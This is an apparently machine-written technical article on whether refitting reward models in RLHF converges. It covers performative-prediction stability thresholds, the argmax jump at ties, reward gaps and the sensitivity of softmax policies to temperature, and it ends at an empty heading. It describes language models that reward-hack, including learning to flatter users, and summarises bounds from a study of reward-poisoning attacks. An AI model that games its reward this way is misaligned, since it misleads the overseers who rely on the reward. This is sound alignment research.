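# Optimization strength and sensitivity to reward changes: argmax discontinuity and inverse temperature

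## Refitted reward models and the condition under which they settle

A reward model is a learned or written function that scores the behaviour of an AI system, and developers train or select the system to score well on it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for fitting language models to human preferences, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model until its responses earn high scores. The scores only approximate what people want. A language model that optimizes them strongly enough tends to find responses that score well but are bad, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimisation. Developers usually respond by gathering judgements on these responses, refitting the reward model and training again. Whether this loop settles depends on how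 much behaviour changes when the reward changes, and that may depend on optimization strength, meaning how strongly the system optimizes the reward.

Suppose an overseer finds that a chat model flatters its users because the reward model scores flattery too highly. She adds comparisons in which the flattering answer loses, refits the reward model and retrains the chat model, and the flattery goes away. The new behaviour may be nearly right, needing only smaller and smaller corrections, or the model may have switched to another flaw just as large.

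*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained a language model against a reward model and listed the behaviours it used to exploit that reward model. They then built about 15,000 new comparisons, each pairing a preferred response with one that showed a listed exploit, added them to the original 30,000 or so, and trained a new reward model. With the new reward model, results on MindEval, a separate evaluation, again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, though the exploits were mostly different. Both reward models had similar accuracy on test data, so this standard check did not indicate how well the retraining would work.

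A longer experiment looks more like convergence. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of refitting. They used a large reward model in place of human judges so that they could compare the score being optimized with the "true" score. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the language model had drifted far from its starting point. After refitting on comparisons from later rounds, it stayed positive even at that distance, and the gap between the two scores narrowed from round to round. The gains flattened after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained in every design they tried.

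These results are compatible. A single refit cannot show whether the next shift would have been smaller. The four-round experiment used a small language model, with the same number of training steps and the same penalty on drift in each round, so it doesn't tell us what would happen with a stronger optimizer. Predicting that requires a condition under which refitting must settle, stated in terms of how strongly behaviour responds to changes in the reward.

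### Goodhart's law and the case for continual correction

Reward hacking is an instance of Goodhart's law, the maxim from economics that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of hospitals that alter patient care to improve their performance figures, possibly harming patients.

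In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of the law. In their model, a person cares about many attributes of the world, a machine's objective includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs among them all. One of their examples is a recommender system whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but gives the system only two of the four to maximize. Whichever two the designer picks, true utility rises at first and later turns negative. More generally, optimizing any fixed incomplete objective eventually drives utility below any given level, provided that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable, and that some neglected attribute can fall far enough.

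Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analysed continual correction, in which a person replaces the objective at regular intervals with one built from the attributes that matter most at that moment. Each replacement then brings a guaranteed improvement, until the most important attributes matter equally, provided that the machine wastes no resources and moves slowly enough between updates to stay in the region where the current objective is trustworthy. Without the assumption about waste, the person's safest policy is to switch the machine off at once. The guarantee also depends on limiting how fast the machine moves, and a refitting loop needs a related limit on how far behaviour moves in proportion to the change in the reward model.

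### Policies, temperatures and distances

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action or response in each situation. For example, a chat model's policy might be to answer a certain question briefly 70% of the time and at length 30% of the time.

An exact optimizer follows an argmax policy, which always takes an action with the highest value. If a long answer scores 1.5 and a short one 1.0, the argmax policy gives the long answer every time. A Boltzmann policy, also called softmax, takes each action with probability proportional to exp(λ × value). The inverse temperature λ = 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, sets how strongly a difference in value affects the choice. The long answer has probability 0.73 at λ = 2 and 0.993 at λ = 10. At λ = 0 the two answers are equally likely, and as λ goes to infinity the policy approaches argmax.

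The total variation distance between two policies in a given situation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. It ranges from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies with no action in common. Raising λ from 2 to 10 in the example moves the policy by 0.26.

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change. Tripling a number has Lipschitz constant 3. A step that jumps from 0 to 1 has no finite constant, because an arbitrarily small change in input can change the output by 1. A contraction is a map from a space to itself with a Lipschitz constant below 1. For example, "halve the number and add 1" is a contraction with constant ½. Starting from 10, repeating it gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on towards 2, its fixed point, which is the only number it leaves unchanged. A complete space is one with no missing limit points,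 such as ordinary Euclidean space. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeating any contraction on a complete space leads to a single fixed point from any start.

### Data that respond to the model

The theory of refitting comes from supervised learning. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) studied predictive models whose deployment changes the data they are supposed to predict. For instance, a bank that scores loan applicants gives them a reason to change whatever the score depends on. The data can also change without anyone gaming the model. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) give the example of drivers who all follow a navigation system's fastest route and so congest it, and they warn against treating performative prediction as just another name for Goodhart's law.

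Let θ be the parameters of the deployed model, and let the distribution map D take θ to D(θ), the distribution of data that deploying the model produces. In Perdomo and colleagues' version, D(θ) depends only on θ, not on earlier deployments. Repeated risk minimization is the simplest form of retraining. It deploys θ₀, collects data from D(θ₀), fits the model θ₁ with the lowest expected loss on those data, deploys θ₁, and repeats. A stable point is a model that already has the lowest expected loss on the data its own deployment produces, so refitting returns the same model.

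The condition that matters most concerns how abruptly D(θ) can change. Perdomo and colleagues define a distribution map as ε-sensitive if, for every two models θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε ‖θ − θ′‖.

Here W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance, or earth mover's distance. If the two distributions are heaps of sand with the same total mass, W₁ is the least work, measured as mass times distance carried, needed to turn one heap into the other. If every data point shifts by 0.1 in the same direction, W₁ is 0.1. Total variation distance does not depend on how far the mass moves, so it is 1 for two distributions that each put all their mass on a single point, even if those points are only 0.1 apart. If no two data points are more than a distance D apart, W₁ is at most D times the total variation distance, so a limit on how much a policy's probabilities change also limits how far the resulting data move.

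In Perdomo and colleagues' bank simulation, each applicant wants a low predicted risk of default but incurs a penalty that grows with the square of the change in their features. The best response to a classifier θ is to shift the adjustable features by −εθ, where a larger ε means a smaller penalty for the same change. Two classifiers one unit apart therefore produce data at most ε apart. The applicants optimize exactly, but their response is still gradual because they choose from a continuous range and the penalty is quadratic.

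### The threshold

The condition also depends on two properties of the loss. The loss is strongly convex with constant m if, as a function of θ, it curves upward at least as much as the parabola (m/2)θ². If new data changes the gradient only slightly, the minimum then moves only slightly. The loss is jointly smooth with constant L if its gradient with respect to θ changes by at most L for each unit of change in θ or in the data point. The squared loss (y − θ)² has m = L = 2.

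From here on, m and L refer to these properties of the loss, λ = 1/τ to the inverse temperature of a policy, and γ only to the discount factor, by which reinforcement learning shrinks a reward for each step of delay. The papers use different notation. Perdomo and colleagues write β for L and γ for m. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write μ for m and γ for the contraction factor. Wolf and colleagues use β for the weight of the penalty that keeps a policy near its starting point, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use L for the number of attributes.

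Perdomo and colleagues' theorem is that repeated risk minimization converges to a unique stable point whenever

ε < m/L.

The proof compares the refitted models G(θ) and G(θ′), which best fit the data from D(θ) and D(θ′), respectively.

1. Consider the expected loss on D(θ), whose minimum lies at G(θ). By strong convexity, its gradient at the other model, G(θ′), has size at least m‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖.
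2. G(θ′) minimizes the expected loss on D(θ′), so on those data the gradient at G(θ′) is zero. (If the minimum lies on the edge of the parameter space, an inequality does the same job.) Whatever gradient appears there on D(θ) comes from the change of data alone. The data moved by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖, and by smoothness the gradient moved by at most L times as much.
3. Putting the two bounds together gives m‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ Lε‖θ − θ′‖, and dividing by m gives

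‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εL/m) ‖θ − θ′‖.

Refitting is therefore a map with Lipschitz constant at most εL/m. If εL/m is below 1, the map is a contraction, so by Banach's theorem it has a unique stable point. After t rounds, the distance to that point is at most (εL/m)ᵗ times the initial distance. Convergence can be much slower when εL/m is close to 1. Reducing the distance a thousandfold takes at most 10 rounds when εL/m is 0.5, but can take 66 when it is 0.9.

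Beyond the threshold the guarantee can fail completely, and Perdomo and colleagues' example needs only one parameter. Take the squared loss, for which m/L = 1, and let the outcome after deploying θ be exactly 1 + εθ. The best fit to a constant outcome is the outcome itself, so each refit replaces θ by 1 + εθ. Starting from 0:

| ε | Successive models | Stable point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, … | 2, and the loop converges to it |
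| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | none |
| 2 | 1, 3, 7, 15, … | −1, and the loop runs away from it |

The last row shows that a stable reward model can exist even when refitting can't reach it, because each correction causes a response larger than the correction.

In the example with a jump, θ lies between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 when θ is at least ½ and 1 when θ is below ½. Refitting alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable point exists. No finite ε bounds this response, because two models on either side of ½ produce data that differ by 1 however close the models are. An argmax policy can jump in the same way when its top two options swap places.

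### How far the guarantee reaches

The threshold is a worst-case condition, so a loop that fails it loses the guarantee of convergence but may still converge, depending on the problem. Khorsandi and colleagues proved that the threshold is tight in the sense that some problems converge no faster than the factor εL/m allows, though others can be much easier. In the credit simulation, Perdomo and colleagues tried several values of the sensitivity ε, and only ε = 0.01 met the condition for repeated risk minimization. They also tested a variant that takes a single gradient step per round. None of their settings met its stricter condition, but it still converged for the smaller values of ε. Both procedures diverged at large ε.

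Strong convexity is a harder requirement to meet. Perdomo and colleagues show that if the loss is convex but not strongly convex, the refitted parameter can alternate between 1 and −1 at any positive ε. The loss of a neural reward model is not even convex in its parameters, so the theorem does not apply to RLHF as practised. It does apply to simpler reward models, such as a weighted sum of known features with bounded values, if the overseer adds a quadratic penalty on the weights. The penalty provides the strong convexity m, and a heavier penalty raises the threshold. But the penalty also limits how closely the reward model fits the new evidence, and fitting that evidence was the purpose of the correction.

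Keeping old data in the refit also stabilizes the loop. In Lee and Zrnic's analysis, if a share α of the data does not respond to the deployed model, the sensitivity threshold becomes m/((1 − α)L), so it doubles when half the data are fixed. In the 2026 reward-hacking case, about two thirds of the comparisons in the refit came from the original set, which by this formula would triple the threshold. Khorsandi and colleagues found a smaller gain in a related framework that measures sensitivity differently, where averaging the data from the last two rounds extends the range of guaranteed convergence by about 15%. Wolf and colleagues also got their best results by pooling the comparisons from all rounds. They credit the larger training set, but their experiment does not separate that explanation from a damping effect.

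A stable model is also not necessarily optimal. Perdomo and colleagues define the optimal model as the one with the lowest loss on the data that it itself brings about. In their example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast, a bias parameter of 0.2 and a sensitivity of 0.2 put the stable forecast parameter at 0.25 and the optimal one at 0.33. For strongly convex losses that do not change too steeply with the data, the two lie within a distance proportional to the sensitivity ε, so they are close when the data respond only weakly to the model. A stable reward model is the best available fit to the responses that its own policy produces, but it can be badly wrong about responses that the policy never gives.

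### From applicants to optimizers

To apply the theorem to a refitting loop, let θ be the parameters of the reward model and let the policy take the place of the loan applicants. The overseer deploys θ, the policy trains against the resulting reward, and D(θ) is the distribution of comparisons the overseer collects from the trained policy. Because D depends only on the current θ, it fits a loop in which the policy restarts from the same point each round. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting this way was the most robust choice, and that policies that continued from the previous round failed to recover once they had overoptimised.

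Lipschitz constants multiply along a chain, so ε is at most the product of three rates: how much the reward changes per unit change in θ, how much the policy changes per unit change in the reward, and how far the collected data move per unit change in the policy. The second rate is the policy's effective sensitivity, taken here in the worst case, and it depends on the optimizer. The other two depend on the reward model and on how the overseer gathers data, and she can influence both. The loan applicants had a modest effective sensitivity because changing their features took money or effort. A language model choosing among separate responses may have nothing comparable limiting how far it shifts, and the guarantee then depends on the value of ε when an optimizer responds to the reward model.

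## Why an exact optimizer can have no finite sensitivity

Suppose a reward model scores a short answer 1.0 and a long answer 1.0 + w, where w is a weight that the overseer can adjust. An argmax policy gives the short answer whenever w is negative and the long one whenever w is positive. Moving w from −0.001 to 0.001 changes the long answer's reward by 0.002 and moves the policy by a total variation distance of 1, a ratio of 500. Moving w from −0.000001 to 0.000001 changes the policy just as much, so the ratio rises to 500,000. The ratio grows without limit as the change in w shrinks, so the policy has no finite Lipschitz constant and its worst-case effective sensitivity is infinite.

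Away from w = 0, the same policy does not change with w, so moving w from 0.3 to 0.8 has no effect. Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, give a similar example in which an agent on a grid receives a reward that is a multiple of its horizontal position. The agent should go right if the multiple is positive and left if it is negative, whatever the multiple's size. They describe optimal policies as usually varying continuously with the reward, apart from sparse jumps. This is a generalization from experience, and they acknowledge that one can contrive exceptions.

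### From rewards to values

In a task with many steps, an exact optimizer compares the values of actions, which include the rewards that come later. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in situation s and acting optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation,

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where R is the reward, γ is the discount factor, E is the average over the possible next situations s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. For a language model, the situation can be the text so far and the action the next token, meaning a word or part of a word.

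Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, followed a reward change through this equation to find where the jump arises. Values turn out to respond in bounded proportion. Let δ be the largest change in the reward for any situation and action, and let d be the largest resulting change in any value. On the right-hand side, R changes by at most δ. The maximum changes by at most d, because the maximum of a list can't change by more than the entry that changes most, and discounting reduces this to γd. So d ≤ δ + γd, which gives

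d ≤ δ/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99, values change by at most 100 times the reward change. They reach this bound when every reward rises by δ, because the optimizer then collects an extra δ, discounted, at every step forever. Since this factor is finite, the jump must arise later, when the optimizer picks the action with the highest value.

### The set of best actions

Berge's maximum theorem describes how the set of best actions changes when the values change. If the values are continuous and the set of actions is compact, as is true for any finite set of actions, then the set of best actions is upper hemicontinuous. Roughly, this means that a small change in the values can remove actions from the set of best actions but can't add one far from those already there.

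An example with three answers, valued at 1.0, 1.0 and 0.6, shows why this happens with finitely many actions. The third answer is 0.4 behind, so it cannot catch up if each value changes by less than 0.2. The first two are tied, so any change that favours one of them, however small, removes the other from the set of best answers.

When actions form a continuous range, the theorem guarantees that if a sequence of rewards approaches R₀, and the best actions under those rewards approach some action a₀, then a₀ is among the best actions under R₀. After a small change from R₀, each new best action is therefore close to one that was best under R₀, though some of the old best actions may have no new one near them.

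Xu concludes from this that if every situation has exactly one best action under R₀ and under all rewards close to R₀, then the optimal policy varies continuously at R₀. With finitely many actions, small enough changes to the reward don't change the optimal policy at all, because the best action has a higher value than the others by some margin.

### The jump at a tie

Suppose instead that actions a₁ and a₂ tie for best in situation s₀, and that the policy takes a₁. To prove that the policy is discontinuous at this reward, Xu must find arbitrarily small reward changes that make a₂ the only best action. Changing the reward directly would affect the value of every action that might later lead to s₀, and Xu would have to track all these effects. Xu avoids this by choosing the new values first, then working out which reward produces them.

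1. Raise the value of a₂ in s₀ by a small amount δ, and leave the values of the other tied actions unchanged. Call the new value function Q_δ. (With a continuous range of actions, a smooth bump around a₂ does the same job.)
2. Rearrange the Bellman equation to define a reward, R_δ(s, a) = Q_δ(s, a) − γ E[max Q_δ(s′, a′)]. By construction, Q_δ satisfies the Bellman equation for this reward. The equation has only one solution for each reward, so Q_δ gives the true optimal values under R_δ.
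3. Compare R_δ with the original reward. The first term has changed by at most δ and the second by at most γδ, so the reward has changed by at most (1 + γ)δ.
4. Under R_δ, a₂ is ahead of a₁ by δ, so an exact optimizer must take a₂. This holds for every positive δ, while the change in the reward goes to zero with δ.

For example, if there is only one situation, both actions return to it. If both also give a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, each has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

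| δ | Reward for a₁ | Reward for a₂ | Value of a₁ | Value of a₂ | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | either |
| 0.01 | 0.991 | 1.001 | 10 | 10.01 | a₂ |
| 0.0001 | 0.99991 | 1.00001 | 10 | 10.0001 | a₂ |

The jump occurs under any tie-breaking rule. If the rule selects a₂ at the tie, the same construction with a₁ and a₂ swapped forces a switch to a₁.

Randomizing among tied actions makes the jump smaller but doesn't remove it. Suppose the policy gives each of k tied actions probability 1/k. After the reward change, a₂ has probability 1 and the others have 0. The probability of a₂ rises by (k − 1)/k, and the probabilities of the other actions fall by the same total amount. The total variation distance is half the sum of these two changes, or (k − 1)/k, which is 0.5 for two tied actions and 0.9 for ten.

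Combining several reward models doesn't guarantee finite sensitivity either. Developers may train one language model on separate reward models, for example one for safety and one for general quality. Xu models this as a weighted average whose weights can depend on the situation but do not change when the reward models do. Since the weights sum to 1, adding the same small change to every reward model changes the average by the same amount, so the construction still works.

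An overseer can also use the jump deliberately. Xu suggests small bonuses or penalties as tie-breakers, for instance to make a model choose one of several equally correct output formats, or a short chain of reasoning over a long one. If the flattering and plain answers in the earlier example tie, a tiny penalty on flattery removes it entirely, but an error of the same size in the next refit could bring it all back.

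These theorems concern the exactly optimal policy, which training only approximates. Xu suggests that training on small samples of data constantly introduces small random disturbances, which could push a policy from one tied option to another. This is plausible, but the theorems do not prove it.

### Why the whole loop inherits the jump

A jump in the policy may not affect a loop that refits the reward model. If two tied answers lead the overseer to collect the same comparisons, the next reward model is the same whichever answer the policy gives. Convergence depends on the whole step from one reward model to the next, not just on the policy.

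Cui and Koeppl (2021), in *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied a loop of this kind. A mean field game represents a very large crowd by one typical agent and the distribution of everyone else, called the mean field. A standard way to solve such a game is to compute the agent's best policy against the current mean field, compute the mean field that would result if everyone adopted it, and repeat. An equilibrium is a mean field that this procedure leaves unchanged. If a reward model's parameters replace the mean field, the procedure has the same form as a refitting loop.

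Their Theorem 2 concerns the feedback map, which takes one mean field to the next. If the agent only ever uses policies from a finite list, this map is either constant or not Lipschitz, and if it is not Lipschitz, it cannot be a contraction. Exact optimizers in finite tasks meet the condition, whether they always take a single action in each situation or split probability equally between tied actions. With three situations and two actions, the first rule allows 2³ = 8 policies, and the second allows 3³ = 27 because each situation has three possibilities.

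The proof is by contradiction. Finitely many policies produce finitely many outcomes, so there is a smallest distance b between any two different outcomes. Suppose the feedback map had a Lipschitz constant C. Take two mean fields that lead to different outcomes, draw a straight line between them, and divide it into steps shorter than b/C. At least one step must join two points with different outcomes, which are at least b apart. But if the Lipschitz constant were C, points less than b/C apart would have outcomes less than b apart, which is a contradiction. For example, if different outcomes are at least 0.1 apart, steps shorter than 0.0001 rule out a constant of 1,000, and shorter steps rule out any larger constant.

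A feedback map with finitely many outcomes is either constant or discontinuous if its domain is connected, meaning that the domain does not fall into separate pieces. A line segment is connected, for example. A continuous map sends a connected set to a connected set, and the only connected sets within a finite collection of points are single points, so the map can be continuous only if it is constant. Discontinuity is a stronger property than having no Lipschitz constant.

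The same argument applies to reward models. The parameters θ usually range over a connected set, such as all possible weights on a list of features. Suppose an exact optimizer selects from finitely many policies, and each policy produces one distribution of comparisons. The distribution map D(θ) then takes finitely many values, so it is either constant or has no finite sensitivity ε. If it is constant, the data do not depend on the reward model, and the loop settles after one refit. Otherwise the condition ε < m/L fails, even if an overseer raises m/L with a heavier penalty on the weights.

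Cui and Koeppl point out that the loop may still converge. The optimizer chooses among finitely many policies, so if each refit depends only on the data from the current policy, some policy must eventually recur, and the loop repeats from then on. It either stays with one policy or cycles among several, as in Cui and Koeppl's example of a crowd that switches between left and right forever. Only finitely many refitted models are then possible, so the reward parameters can't grow without limit as they did in the earlier example with ε = 2.

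### How much change a reward gap absorbs

The jump requires a tie, or a reward change large enough to create one. The size of that change depends on the reward gap, g, the difference in value between the best action and the next best. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) worked out how much rewards can change before a gap closes in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*. In their setting, a system learns the values of actions from the rewards it receives, and an attacker alters each reward by up to Δ to make the system learn a different policy.

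They proved that the learned values eventually stay within Δ/(1 − γ) of the true ones. In the worst case, the value of the best action falls by that amount and the value of its rival rises by as much, so the gap shrinks by 2Δ/(1 − γ). The original optimal policy therefore survives whenever

Δ < (1 − γ)g/2,

where g is the smallest gap in any situation. The guarantee holds even if the attacker varies the changes from step to step in response to what the system has learned. For an exact optimizer facing a fixed change in the reward, it follows directly from Xu's bound on values.

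For γ = 0.99 and g = 0.02, the guaranteed tolerance is only 0.0001. The gap is 200 times as large, but a small reward change can accumulate over many steps. If the two actions lead to paths that never meet, lowering every reward on the better path by 0.0001 and raising every reward on the other by 0.0001 closes the gap. If both actions lead to the same next situation and the original situation never recurs, later rewards affect both actions equally, so closing the gap takes a change of 0.01.

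Zhang and colleagues also show that any Δ above (1 + γ)g/2, which is 0.0199 in this example, is enough to make the runner-up the best action. Their proof chooses new values and inverts the Bellman equation, the method Xu later used at a tie. Between 0.0001 and 0.0199, the outcome depends on the task. Both limits equal g/2 when there are no later rewards, for example when a reward model scores a complete response that counts as one action.

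If a refit changes the reward by less than the tolerance, an exact optimizer keeps the same policy, so the data stay the same and the loop has settled. The loan applicants were less stable, since they moved a little after every change in the classifier. But a correction smaller than the tolerance also has no effect. An overseer who raises the penalty on flattery in small steps may see no change for several rounds and then see the flattering answer disappear all at once.

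Zhang and colleagues recommend designing rewards with large gaps between the best action and the rest. These gaps need to be large relative to the overseer's corrections. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would therefore not help much, because the corrections would normally grow by the same factor. The guarantee for a whole policy depends on its smallest gap, so a single near-tie can make the tolerance tiny, even if switching actions there would leave behaviour in every other situation unchanged.

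### Exact optimizers that respond gradually

With a continuous range of actions and a suitable cost, an exact optimizer can have finite sensitivity. Suppose it starts at a point x₀ and moves to a point x. It earns θ·x and pays a cost that grows with the square of the distance moved, so it maximizes

θ·x − (c/2)|x − x₀|².

At the maximum, the gradient θ − c(x − x₀) is zero, which gives

x = x₀ + θ/c.

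Changing θ by one unit moves the best action by 1/c, whatever the starting value of θ. The effective sensitivity is therefore 1/c, even though the optimizer is exact. We measure distance between actions, consistent with the Wasserstein distance in the condition ε < m/L. The loan applicants responded in the same way, with ε in place of 1/c.

The sensitivity still rises as the penalty for moving, c, shrinks. Let x₀ = 1, and suppose the overseer refits θ to the x she observes, using the squared loss. Each refit then replaces θ by 1 + θ/c, as in the earlier one-parameter example with ε = 1/c. Although the optimizer is equally exact in both cases, θ converges to 2 if c = 2 and diverges if c = 0.5.

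The 1/c figure applies when the reward changes through its slope, θ, as when an overseer adjusts the weights on a fixed list of features. A change limited only in height can move the best action further, because it can add a narrow spike to the reward at some distance from the current best action. If no action's reward changes by more than δ, the best action can move by up to 2√(δ/c). This distance goes to zero as δ does, so the best action doesn't jump. But the distance shrinks more slowly than δ, so there is no finite Lipschitz constant.

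A continuous range of actions does not remove the jump without the curved penalty. If x can lie anywhere between −1 and 1 and there is no penalty for moving, maximizing θx gives x = −1 for every negative θ and x = 1 for every positive θ. At θ = 0, all actions tie. With any positive c, each θ has a single best action, and the jump disappears.

The reward can also cancel the curvature of the cost. Let x₀ = 0 and let the reward be θx + (K/2)x², which curves upward. If c is greater than K, the best action is θ/(c − K) until it reaches the end of the range, so the sensitivity is 1/(c − K), higher than before. If c is less than K, the optimizer always goes to one end of the range, and the jump at θ = 0 returns. A cost on changing behaviour therefore guarantees a gradual response only if it curves more strongly than the reward. This is hard to ensure with a neural reward model, which may have many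 peaks.

The discontinuity therefore comes from ties between actions that lie apart, not from exactness alone. When the options are separate, a gradual change in the reward can't move an exact optimizer from one option to another without passing through a tie. A language model chooses among separate responses, but it can shift its probabilities between them gradually. Xu proves that entropy regularization, a bonus for spreading probability, gives the policy a finite Lipschitz constant.

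## How a Boltzmann policy's sensitivity grows with inverse temperature

Adding an entropy bonus to the optimizer's objective removes the jump at a tie. The entropy of a policy π in a given situation is H(π) = −Σ πᵢ log πᵢ, with natural logarithms. It is 0 if the policy always takes the same action and log k if it spreads its probability evenly over k actions. Suppose the actions have values v₁, …, vₖ and the optimizer maximizes expected value plus τ times entropy:

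Σ πᵢvᵢ + τH(π).

Gao and Pavel (2017) show in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory* that the Boltzmann policy at temperature τ is the only maximizer of the entropy-regularized objective. Adding probability to action i raises the objective at a rate of vᵢ − τ log πᵢ − τ. At the maximum, this rate must be the same for every action, because otherwise moving probability from one action to another would raise the objective. So vᵢ − τ log πᵢ is constant across actions, which makes πᵢ proportional to exp(vᵢ/τ), or exp(λvᵢ) with λ = 1/τ. The entropy term makes the objective strictly concave, so there is only one maximum even when the values tie.

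A Boltzmann policy chooses actions with exactly the same probabilities as an argmax policy applied to noisy values. Gao and Pavel describe adding independent noise to each value and then taking the action with the highest total. The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, with a spread proportional to the temperature τ. A small change in the values alters the choice only when the two highest totals are almost equal, and more noise makes this less likely.

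The smoothing lowers the expected reward. The argmax policy has zero entropy, and no policy has entropy above log k, so the Boltzmann policy's expected value is at most τ log k below the best value. At τ = 0.1, the loss is at most 0.07 with two actions and 0.69 with a thousand.

### A penalty for leaving the starting policy

Developers who train language models usually penalize drift from a starting policy π₀ instead of rewarding entropy. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π‖π₀) = Σ πᵢ log(πᵢ/π₀ᵢ), which is 0 only when the two policies are identical. The optimizer then maximizes

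Σ πᵢvᵢ − τ KL(π‖π₀),

and the solution is

π*ᵢ = π₀ᵢ exp(λvᵢ)/Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The penalty coefficient is the temperature. Some papers write β for this coefficient and others write β for its inverse, λ.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves the formula by rewriting the objective as τ log Z − τ KL(π‖π*). Only the KL divergence depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π = π*. Any other policy falls short of the maximum objective by τ times its divergence from π*. At τ = 0.001, a policy with a divergence of 5 falls short by only 0.005. Training can therefore come very close to the maximum and still produce a policy quite unlike π*.

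If π₀ is uniform, the KL penalty is τ(log k − H(π)). It then differs from the entropy bonus only by a constant, so the entropy version is a special case, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes.

Any other starting policy gives some actions a head start. For two actions,

log(π*₁/π*₂) = log(π₀₁/π₀₂) + λ(v₁ − v₂).

Suppose the starting policy gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time. The trained policy gives them equally often when the flattering answer's reward is higher by τ log 9, where τ is the temperature. This required lead is 0.22 at τ = 0.1 and 0.0022 at τ = 0.001. It is always positive, but it approaches zero as the temperature falls.

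A KL penalty can smooth the training process as well as its endpoint. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses differential equations to approximate the training of a language model on the verdicts of an unreliable checker. Without a penalty, the share of bad answers goes to 0 or 1, depending on whether a measure of the checker's accuracy is above or below zero. With any positive KL penalty, the share settles between 0 and 1, at a value that varies smoothly with the checker's accuracy.

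### The slope of the policy

To find how a Boltzmann policy responds to a small change in one value, take the logarithm of its formula:

log πᵢ = λvᵢ − log Σ exp(λvⱼ).

With a KL penalty there is an extra term, log π₀ᵢ, which does not depend on the values and so does not affect the derivative. Differentiating with respect to vⱼ gives λ(1 − πᵢ) if i = j and −λπⱼ otherwise. Multiplying by πᵢ turns the derivative of log πᵢ into the derivative of πᵢ:

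∂πᵢ/∂vᵢ = λπᵢ(1 − πᵢ), and ∂πᵢ/∂vⱼ = −λπᵢπⱼ for j ≠ i.

These derivatives form the Jacobian matrix λ(Diag(π) − ππᵀ), where Diag(π) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ππᵀ has entries πᵢπⱼ.

Suppose λ = 10 and three answers have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Raising the value of the most likely answer by 0.01 raises its probability by about 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.025. The probabilities of the other two answers fall by about 0.015 and 0.010, in proportion to their original sizes. Raising all three values by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged.

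### From λ to λ/2

A Lipschitz constant for the policy limits how much this matrix can magnify a change, and its value depends on the norms used to measure changes. The ℓ₁ norm of a list of changes is the sum of their absolute sizes, the ℓ₂ norm is their straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute size. In general, the ℓp norm is the pth root of the sum of the pth powers of the absolute sizes.

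Gao and Pavel proved that the Lipschitz constant in the ℓ₂ norm is at most λ. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, halved this to λ/2 and extended it to every ℓp norm with p at least 1. In row i of the Jacobian, the absolute entries add up to

λπᵢ(1 − πᵢ) + λπᵢ(1 − πᵢ) = 2λπᵢ(1 − πᵢ).

This row sum is at most λ/2, with equality when πᵢ = ½. The matrix is symmetric, so its column sums have the same bound. The largest row sum is the Lipschitz constant at that point in the ℓ∞ norm, and the largest column sum is the constant in the ℓ₁ norm. A standard inequality then extends the bound to the ℓₚ norms in between.

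No constant smaller than λ/2 works for all policies. In the ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ norms, the slope reaches λ/2 whenever one action has probability ½, regardless of how the rest is divided among the other actions. In the ℓₚ norms with 1 < p < ∞, if there are more than two actions, the slope approaches but never reaches λ/2 as the probabilities of two actions approach ½ and the others approach zero.

Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, also derive a Lipschitz constant of ½ for the softmax function at λ = 1, correcting a value of 1 in earlier work. They find ¼ for the logistic function, which gives the probability of one of two actions as a function of the gap between their values. The two constants are consistent because a change of up to δ in each value can change the gap by 2δ, so a slope of λ/4 per unit of gap is a slope of λ/2 per unit of δ.

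Nair also tested the bound on small reinforcement-learning agents in two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. He slightly changed the agents' action scores in 25,000 situations and measured how much the action probabilities changed. The ratio of the change in probabilities to the change in scores rose in proportion to λ. In the pole task at λ = 4, it was 1.9996, just under the bound of 2. This confirms the bound for the step from scores to probabilities. The agents had random weights and he did not retrain them, so the test does not measure how a trained policy responds to a new reward.

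### Total variation and the largest reward change

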